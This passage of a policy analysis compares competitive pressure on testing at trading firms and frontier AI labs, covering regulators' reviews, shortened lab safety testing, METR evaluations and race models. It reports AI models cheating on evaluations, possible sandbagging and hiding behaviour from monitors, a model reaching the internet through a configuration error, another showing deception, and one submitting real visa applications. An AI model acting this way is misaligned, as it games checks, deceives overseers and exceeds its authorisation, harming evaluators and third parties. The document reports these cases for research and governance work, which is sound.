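EU supervisors have looked more closely at live controls than at testing. Their main review followed Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022, which briefly sent Nordic shares down sharply. ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires to a sample of firms, then launched a joint review of pre-trade risk controls, as ESMA (2024) announced. Most firms had such controls, but their setup and management varied and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The published summary doesn't give the number of firms or the share with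 weak controls.

The guidance that followed covers some familiar mistakes. ESMA tells firms to compare the total size of the small orders a program sends with the size of the original order, so that a loop can't keep trading after the customer's order has been filled. Knight's router lacked this check in 2012. ESMA also rejects the idea that a trader can freely override a "hard" limit, which is relevant to the Citigroup case.

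ESMA is strict about independence in live monitoring. The head of a trading desk doesn't count as independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department doesn't have enough power to challenge them. The briefing contains no equivalent standard for the people who test a program before launch. A firm could follow the briefing and still let a program's developer run the tests, provided the right person approved the launch.

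The briefing's only general finding on testing practice is that its scope, frequency and intensity "vary significantly across the industry". ESMA links this to the size and complexity of firms' businesses, which is reasonable, since a firm with one slow program needs fewer tests than a firm with hundreds of fast ones. But supervisors had also diverged. ESMA (2026) cited testing, among other areas, when it explained why national authorities needed common guidance. If some authorities require less testing than others, the firms they supervise can launch sooner without breaking any rule those authorities enforce.

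There is less evidence from the US. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has five sections under market integrity, including one on the market access rule but none on testing trading programs. The SEC's market access rule gives FINRA specific order checks to inspect, and no rule on testing is equally specific.

### Competition, neglect or a shortage of staff

The weaknesses that supervisors found look more like neglect than haste. Out-of-date policies and unclear responsibilities tend to build up over years, and they resemble the problems at Knight. None of the published findings describes a firm that stopped a test early because a rival was about to launch. However, the FCA didn't report asking about this, and firms are unlikely to admit it in a self-assessment.

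In the FCA's sample, the larger firms generally had the most thorough self-assessments. The firms that won most of the London races were probably among the larger ones in the industry. If competition on speed were the main cause of weak controls, one might expect those firms to have the worst records. The FCA's finding fits better with the simpler explanation that small firms have fewer people to do the work. This isn't strong evidence, because a large firm can also afford staff who are good at writing self-assessments.

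Competition could still explain one pattern. Many of the ten firms had strong controls on live orders, and the FCA reminded firms that they must also test properly before deployment. Relying on live controls instead of testing would make commercial sense for a firm competing to deploy first, but also for a firm with no close rivals that wanted to save money on testers.

There is better evidence that the rules improved records and management. The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since 2018, and that most firms understood the requirements better and had more mature governance. It didn't conclude that firms tested for longer or caught more faults. Having to explain their tests to a regulator each year could plausibly have led firms to do both, but nobody has published measurements of either.

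### No record from before the rules

Suppose that seven of ten firms test well today. Two invented histories would both lead to this result:

| Year | Firms testing well if competition did harm and rules repaired it | Firms testing well if practice steadily improved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2010 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2025 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A review carried out in 2025 can't show whether competition did great damage to testing before the rules reversed it, or whether testing improved even during the most intense years of the speed race.

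The FCA's 2018 review comes closest to a baseline, because it appeared about a month after RTS 6 took effect and must have relied largely on earlier practice. But firms had been expected to test their algorithms under EU guidelines since 2012, and they had been competing on speed for more than a decade. The 2018 review also covered algorithmic trading in wholesale markets, while the 2025 sample contained only proprietary trading firms. Some of the difference between the two reviews could therefore reflect which firms the FCA chose.

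The rules also changed what supervisors can see, and better records make later testing look better even if developers do the same work as before. Some firms in the 2025 review tested without formal written procedures. A reviewer who relied on documents alone might have recorded such a firm in 2008 as having no testing, and then recorded a great improvement once someone wrote the procedure down.

The industry average would also improve if the most careless firms of 2010 went bankrupt or sold themselves to rivals, even without any surviving firm changing its habits.

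The SEC has data on exchanges that could answer part of the question. Under Regulation SCI, exchanges must report system disruptions and, every quarter, the material system changes they have completed, begun or planned, with dates. The SEC could calculate how many disruptions followed each hundred changes, which is a much better measure than a count of outages. It could also see how often exchanges postponed a launch, and whether they did so less often when a competitor was about to introduce something similar. The reports needn't include how long an exchange tested each change, so the SEC would have to ask for that.

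Some earlier evidence may survive. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) calls the rule an "updated and formalized" framework, and it replaced a voluntary program that began in 1989, in which exchanges told the SEC about outages and major system changes. The program's files would be incomplete, since nobody had to report, but they cover the years before the rule.

For trading firms, a comparison between Europe and the United States could partly make up for the missing baseline. EU and UK rules require tests of trading programs, while the CFTC's principles leave the matter to exchanges. According to the FCA, many firms develop and deploy algorithms globally but put them through local approval in the UK. Researchers could compare how long the same firm tests similar programs for London and for Chicago. Longer tests in London would suggest that the rules lengthened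 testing. Tests of equal length would be harder to interpret, because a global firm may simply apply the stricter standard everywhere.

### Whether testing longer still puts a firm behind

A rule can remove the disadvantage of testing by making every rival wait too. In the toy model of when to launch, a firm with fast rivals tested for 13.9 days and expected to make $2.5 million. If it alone tested for 20 days, it would expect to make about $170,000 less, because its rivals would gain on it in the extra time.

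Now suppose a rule requires everyone to test for at least 20 days, that the firm's rivals would also have chosen 13.9 days, and that the strategy loses value only because rivals catch up. The rivals also catch up about six days later, so the extra testing doesn't shorten the firm's lead. Its expected loss from faults falls from $2.5 million to about $1.4 million, and it expects to make about $3.6 million. Every firm is better off, although none would have tested for 20 days without the rule.

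The rule would not help a firm that wanted to test for longer than the legal minimum. A 21st day of testing would cost the firm about $240,000 in lost value and save only about $130,000 in expected losses, so the minimum would tend to become the normal length of a test.

The actual rules give much less protection than this invented one. They specify kinds of test, so a firm in London can't lawfully gain an advantage over its local rivals by skipping simulation altogether. But a firm that spends an afternoon on simulation and one that spends three weeks can both comply, and the second still launches later. In US futures markets, no federal rule prevents a trading firm from skipping simulation.

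The market access rule worked better in this respect because every order had to pass the same kinds of check, and anyone could see whether a broker had them. Testing has no comparably simple unit. A fixed testing period, such as 20 days, would be easy to enforce but far too long for a trivial edit and possibly too short for a new strategy. It would also penalize firms that automate their tests, and could force a firm to either keep running a program with a known fault or switch it off until the repaired version had completed the period.

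## What is known about release pressure and testing at AI labs

Before releasing a model, a frontier AI lab checks for several kinds of problem, including dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for such capabilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and top management can reject the advice. In mid-2026 OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the models.

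The lab also tests the model's behavior, for instance whether it deceives people or does things nobody asked it to do, and checks whether people can get around the safeguards against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some outside organizations run their own tests, others review the lab's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own fields.

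Some of these tests are much easier to hurry than others. A lab can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. It takes longer to fine-tune the model (train it further on specialized data) to see how dangerous a determined person could make it, or to have biologists work through realistic scenarios with it.

### The report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had gone through six months of testing, while testers of o3, released later in April 2025, had only days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough testing with fewer resources. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests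 in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Another reason the sources gave was that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Two other complaints concerned what OpenAI tested. It had promised to fine-tune models to check how they could be misused, for example to develop weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development, and then kept changing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

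OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

Automation could well explain much of the fall in elapsed time. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would run the fine-tuning test on an older model and skip it on a newer one, since a more capable model gives more reason to run it. The reply about checkpoints is harder for outsiders to judge, because even a small later change can matter, as in trading software, and only OpenAI knew how much the models had changed.

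The comparison between six months and a few days also has problems. The six months may cover everyone's work on GPT-4 from start to finish, while the few days are what some testers of o3 had. GPT-4 was a single large step after a long gap, and a lab that releases smaller updates more often may reasonably test each one for less time. Several outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm it independently.

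### How long outside testers had

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. It ran preliminary tests and found that the model performed between two older models, and this finding agreed with OpenAI's own results.

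Two months later, METR tested o3 and a smaller related model, o4-mini, "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected that the models would have performed better with more testing effort. A rushed test like this tends to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

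| Model | Time known | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months, for testing as a whole | Included outside evaluations of early checkpoints |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | One week for METR | Preliminary tests of an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | "Days" for some testers of o3, "relatively short" for METR | METR used simple scaffolds only |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Several weeks for outside reviewers | Review of OpenAI's fine-tuning methods and results |
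| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | No figure in METR's report | Final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning |

These few entries don't form a trend. The reviewers of gpt-oss, for example, had several weeks, but they were checking OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI may have allowed more time because anyone would be able to download and modify the model, and OpenAI could not take it back after release.

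"Less testing" can mean less elapsed time, fewer hours of work or fewer automated tests. If ten people test one model for 26 weeks and fifty people later test another for one week, the elapsed time falls by 96% and the hours of work by about 81%. But if software also runs ten times as many test conversations on the second model, automated testing has increased. Labs and evaluators don't seem to publish the hours their testers work, so outsiders can't make this comparison for real models.

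Some evidence suggests that automation has widened the scope of tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a new checklist of questions also made METR more confident in its results. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that uses past conversations to predict how a new model may behave after launch. According to AI Brief (2026), the method drew on about 1.3 million conversations and had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If it predicts a behavior in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the real number should be between about 7 and 15 half the time.

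Such a method can quickly do what would take human testers years, but it can miss rare behaviors, as a short live trial of a trading program can. A behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 12% chance of appearing in 1.3 million.

### When more time would not have helped much

Cheating by the model complicated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and a longer deadline alone wouldn't have solved that problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

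The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust, but still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend in AI progress.

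A few more days of testing on the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and the same disagreement about how to count it. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on. These take time to design, but METR could design them before it receives a model. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behavior from a lab's monitors, and that no traditional pre-release test could rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

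OpenAI has since named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first "embedded" assessors, with a secure place to work on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 16, 2026). If this works well, the number of days assessors get before a launch will become a worse measure of outside scrutiny, because they could start long before there is a launch date.

Evaluations of single models may be getting rarer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports from 2025 that METR wrote in partnership with a developer. It lists two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and none on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. METR also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026, so it may have moved its staff to work it thought more useful.

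The labs have some control over what outside assessors can publish. OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval before an assessor publishes work on an unreleased model. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions about Sol after OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. The review evidently didn't stop METR from complaining about the short time it had with o3. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors, but METR accepts only free use of the models for this work, not payment.

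### Commitments that depend on rivals

AI labs have openly written into their policies that they may adjust their safeguards in response to a competitor, which a trading firm that tested less for the same reason would hardly have put in its procedures. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

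The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model. But the clause lets the least careful lab with a comparable model determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a hypothetical ten-point scale and a rival launched with a 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective, as the clause requires.

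Other labs' policies have included similar conditions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

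These clauses are good evidence that labs expect competition to affect their safety decisions. They are weaker evidence about testing, because they concern a model's safeguards more than the time spent testing it. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using its clause, whereas a lab can shorten a test without telling anyone.

The exact wording of AI companies' safety frameworks has begun to matter more. Twelve companies have published frameworks, and new laws increasingly use them to hold the companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). No US law required OpenAI to test its models when its testing first made news. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* now sets out how it assesses risks under a state law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act.

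### Two pauses and a canceled model

OpenAI slowed some of its training in the second half of 2026 despite competitive pressure. In July an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

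OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

Another pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described it as the second in three months.

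On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The cancellation is the strongest evidence here against the claim that labs will release whatever they have, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away over its test results.

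OpenAI may not have given up much, though. It had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so it went without a new top model for about two to seven weeks longer than planned.

The pauses are less useful as evidence about testing. Both followed security failures, so they show that OpenAI would stop after something had gone wrong, as many trading firms also did. The September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and in August a significant number of Astra's tests had to wait for more secure environments. For a while, OpenAI did less testing of its most capable models because the tests themselves had become dangerous. The August pause also did not delay a launch for long. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it launched GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks later.

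The changes to OpenAI's procedures may last longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for three stages: research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI admits that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases.

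A stage of limited internal use between testing and release can catch failures that the tests miss. In July, an OpenAI model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not covered, and OpenAI noticed only because a limited number of its own staff were using the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then let staff use the model again.

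OpenAI also wants a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable) before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is still more a goal than a working procedure.

It is also unclear who does the work. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

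### What the pace of releases shows

Labs kept releasing models quickly throughout this period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On November 18, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, by the count of the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

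If a lab tested a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a single competitor working at Google's pace would release about 15 models in that time. A product manager would understandably object to that delay.

But frequent releases don't prove that the tests are short. If a lab launches four models every seven weeks and tests each for twelve weeks, it has about seven models in testing at any time. It would need enough testers and computers for all seven, though models from the same family can share some of the work. Finding out whether Google does this would require the date testing began on each model, which a list of launches doesn't include.

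### A baseline, a comparison and a stated reason

OpenAI has a rough public baseline for testing time, and no trading firm has made one public. People involved say testing time fell steeply between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released about two years apart. But the baseline relies on a single starting point, and there is little data to extend it past 2025 because later reports describe access and methods more fully than time. Testing at OpenAI could have become shorter, longer or just different since then.

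Comparisons between labs are harder to find because every frontier lab faces the same few competitors, with no obvious group under less pressure. The closest comparison is from August 2026, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Two close rivals made opposite decisions in the same month, which suggests that competition leaves a lab some freedom to choose, but doesn't show which lab tested more.

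A better comparison would use launches from a single lab. If outside testers regularly had one week with a model when a rival was about to release something, and three weeks otherwise, competition would be the most likely reason. METR's single week with GPT-4.5 could be one data point, but the comparison would need dozens more.

The AI record has clearly stronger evidence than the trading record of why a company hurried. People involved in testing o3 said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with named competitors, and no enforcement case against a trading firm contains a statement as direct. The people who described the o3 testing were anonymous, and they may not have known why executives chose the launch date. Still, OpenAI's published reply defended the quality of the tests and gave no other reason for the hurry.

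The company has since described this incentive itself. When OpenAI proposed shared safety limits for all labs at the end of November 2026, it argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of its post. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because its pause looks more responsible if it hurt the company, and that harm also supports the case for binding its rivals. An email that fixed the launch date of o3, and a list of the tests still unfinished that day, would be much better evidence than the company's statement or the testers' complaints.

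## How far the trading record carries over to AI labs

Writers on AI risk have cited trading failures for at least a decade. Most use the accidents to show that automated systems can do great damage quickly. The evidence for that lesson is much better than the evidence for the separate lesson about competition and testing.

### What AI researchers have taken from the accidents

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a timeline of AI failures, says that "complex AI stock trading software" caused the 2010 flash crash. This overstates the evidence, since the official account begins with a mutual fund's sell order.

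*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more careful, noting that later research found the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. It uses the case to show how interacting programs can destabilize a system. The trading record supports this use well, since longer tests of any single program would probably have missed the problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study and adds that AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to automated trading had taken years even though prices fell within minutes. None of the three case studies discusses how firms had tested their programs.

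*Deployment Corrections* (2023) cites Knight Capital's loss as an example of a failure too fast for people to manage by hand, and *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites it as part of the case for outside assurance of AI systems. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) does discuss Knight's practices, and uses them to argue for verification standards. But it says that an installation script failed silently, while according to the SEC, a technician forgot to copy the code to one server.

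*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives four controls from the Knight case: checking every server after an installation, removing dead code, handling alerts promptly, and automating rollback. The first two would probably have prevented the failure. Automated rollback could have made it worse, as the technicians' manual rollback did.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) puts the chance of failure at about 98% for each Knight deployment. It gets this figure by dividing Knight's $440 million loss by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million, then by an automation rating of 0.9. This treats the loss from one morning as the average loss per deployment. If the figure were right, almost every Knight release would have ended in disaster. If, hypothetically, one of 200 comparable releases had failed this way, the rate would be 0.5%.

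*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that companies respond to rivals' announcements with releases of their own, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". It argues that if one company tests less to launch sooner, the others come under pressure to match it. That is plausible, but checking whether evaluations are often cut short would take lists of planned evaluations, which labs don't generally publish.

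Few proposals for AI borrow directly from financial rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a US bill from July 2026, treats the independence of auditors as a lesson from finance. The Federation of American Scientists modeled its proposed hub for AI incident reports on cybersecurity. The AI "kill switch" in a House bill has little in common with the trading safeguard of the same name. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, whereas in trading the firm or the exchange normally controls the switch.

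### Models of an AI race

The best-known formal argument that rivalry makes AI less safe is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

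Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can keep its place as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and e at 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%.

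Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1) for n teams. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These numbers follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities.

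The model has one prize and one winner, as in the winner-takes-all case in trading, where faster rivals clearly lead firms to test for less time. Labs may be in that position if the first to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage. But several labs now sell competing AI models, and a lab that launches a month late can still find customers. For ordinary releases, the pressure to shorten testing is probably weaker than in the model.

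Later models add reasons for restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for both to hold back, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is doing so. Being able to see a rival slow down can therefore help sustain an agreement, whereas in the earlier model, knowing that a rival is close can tempt a team to cut safety.

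*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders may discover that a company has ignored safety, after which nobody adopts its product. Otherwise, companies divide the market in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, it would win 60% of the market instead of 50% against one careful rival, but a one-in-six chance of discovery would cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and the risk of a disaster. It suggests that testing records could change companies' behavior as well as measure it, if customers care about what the records reveal.

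In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a race game chose the option labeled Unsafe more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game made Unsafe faster by design, so it can't show whether skipping tests helps a real lab. The results suggest researchers should compare labs that are behind with labs that are ahead, as well as measuring how intense the race is.

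### Where the industries differ

The last column of this table gives a rough judgment of how each difference affects the chance that AI labs will cut testing, compared with trading firms. The judgments don't all carry equal weight.

| Feature | Trading firms | Frontier AI labs | Cuts at labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the firm, up to its capital | Often users and outsiders | Likelier |
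| How quickly failure shows | Usually within minutes | Within minutes or after months | Likelier |
| Whether anyone can reverse the harm | Partly, by canceling trades | A lab can withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded copies or a completed attack | Less likely if the lab would pay for the harm |
| Whether a tester can specify a correct result | Usually, for a simple order | Often not, for open-ended work | Likelier |
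| How many firms compete | Dozens, with a few far ahead | Roughly five | Slightly less likely |
| What the law requires | Tests in the EU and UK, order checks in the US | Safety frameworks in three US states, evaluations of the most capable models in the EU | Slightly less likely than at US trading firms |
| Whether firms report incidents | Exchanges must, but many trading firms' errors stay private | Increasingly, to state and federal officials | Less likely |

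The most important question is who bears the loss, because a firm that bears only part of it has less reason to test. A lab whose model helps a stranger commit a crime may bear very little of the loss, although lawsuits and damage to its reputation give it some reason to be careful.

A slow failure is also harder to connect with a skipped test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed the submissions in October. A trading firm that sent 20 mistaken orders would normally find them in its accounts the same day.

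Tests of trading software often have a correct answer. For example, a router told to buy 500 shares should stop at 500. By contrast, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating as success. A manager who wants to launch can dismiss an ambiguous result like that more easily than a test in which a router bought too many shares.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. With so few competitors, the labs can watch each other closely and may find it easier to agree on standards. But each also has a large share of the market to lose, so the small number of labs is only a weak reason to expect longer tests.

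### Safeguards that slow the product

The spread of unfiltered access is evidence that competition weakens safeguards that slow the product, and the trading record supports this inference better than any other. AI labs use similar safeguards when they screen each request or answer for misuse. The screening takes time and computing power, and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Customers can compare two models and switch to the one that refuses less, much as some trading firms moved to brokers with looser checks.

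The inference from trading to AI labs is most likely to fail if it is extended from live screening to pre-deployment testing. Customers experience screening every time they use a model, but a longer test only delays the launch. Labs could therefore keep testing thoroughly while they loosen their screening. Some customers may also prefer stricter screening. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has good reason to want tight controls, whereas many trading firms that used unfiltered market access were paying for speed.

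### Testing rules that firms write for themselves

Infinium and Marquette both skipped tests that their own rules required. This suggests that AI labs will also break their own testing rules when nobody outside enforces them.

The weak step is from two firms to a general tendency, because enforcement cases can't show how often firms break their own rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in a letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow their own commitments. This lack of insight is a good reason to inspect the companies, but it isn't evidence that they break their commitments.

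AI labs also differ from trading firms in that they publish their own frameworks, and California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own. But a lab can write its framework loosely enough that it never has to break the rules. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals gives it some of that freedom, and a framework that specifies types of tests but not how long they must last permits very short ones. Counting broken rules at AI labs could therefore miss most of the cuts in testing.

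### Rules that bind every rival

Common rules might let AI labs be careful without being put at a competitive disadvantage, as they can in trading. The evidence is the broad support for the market access rule and the toy model's result that requiring every firm to test for a minimum time can leave each firm better off.

Shared testing rules keep careful firms from losing ground only if they cover every serious rival. Any order that reached a US stock exchange had to go through a registered broker, so a trading firm couldn't avoid the checks by using a foreign one. But an AI developer in another country can publish a model that anyone can download. A few more weeks of testing will put the regulated labs at little disadvantage if such developers are months behind, but the disadvantage will remain if they are close.

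The rules must also set comparable requirements for each lab. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three US bills that differ greatly in what they would require. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public deployment, and would require the models to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do less to make rivals wait for each other.

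The SAFE AI Act could also affect testing indirectly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In the toy model, a limit that keeps rivals from catching up as quickly makes firms test longer, all else equal. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so labs would pay for more of the harm, as trading firms do.

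Government testing can also create pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for assessment before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If labs submit four models a month and CAISI can thoroughly assess two, the backlog grows by two a month until someone delays the launches or shortens the assessments. The institute adds that, because there are only about five labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private assessment industry.

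### Records that would show whether testing fell

Trading never had a record that compared planned tests with completed ones across many launches. Labs could create one by keeping four things for every release:

- a test plan, dated before testing begins, with the expected length of each test;
- the dates on which each test started and finished, and the version of the model that testers used;
- every waiver, meaning a decision to launch with a planned test shortened or unfinished, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it;
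- every near miss, meaning a fault that a test, a monitor or a limited release caught before it did harm.

With these records, researchers could compare launches that came close in time to a rival's with other launches. Suppose labs left planned tests unfinished in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Researchers would need records of about 42 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five labs with ten launches a year each would produce enough records in about two years, if half of the launches came close to a rival's.

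Launch dates alone could mislead, because a lab may hurry to beat a competitor's release that never happens, or may not know about one that does. The reasons given on the waivers would help. A manager is unlikely to write that the reason was to beat a competitor, but if many waivers cite a fixed launch date, an investigator could use them to decide which emails to request.

Labs could also improve their scores by planning fewer tests. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare each plan with the one for the previous model and ask why any test was dropped. Counts of near misses can mislead too, because a lab with better monitoring will find more of them. Labs would also need a common definition of a near miss. The exchanges the Chicago Fed interviewed had no common definition of a runaway program.

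Current laws and proposals would collect parts of this record:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main information it would produce |
|---|---|---|
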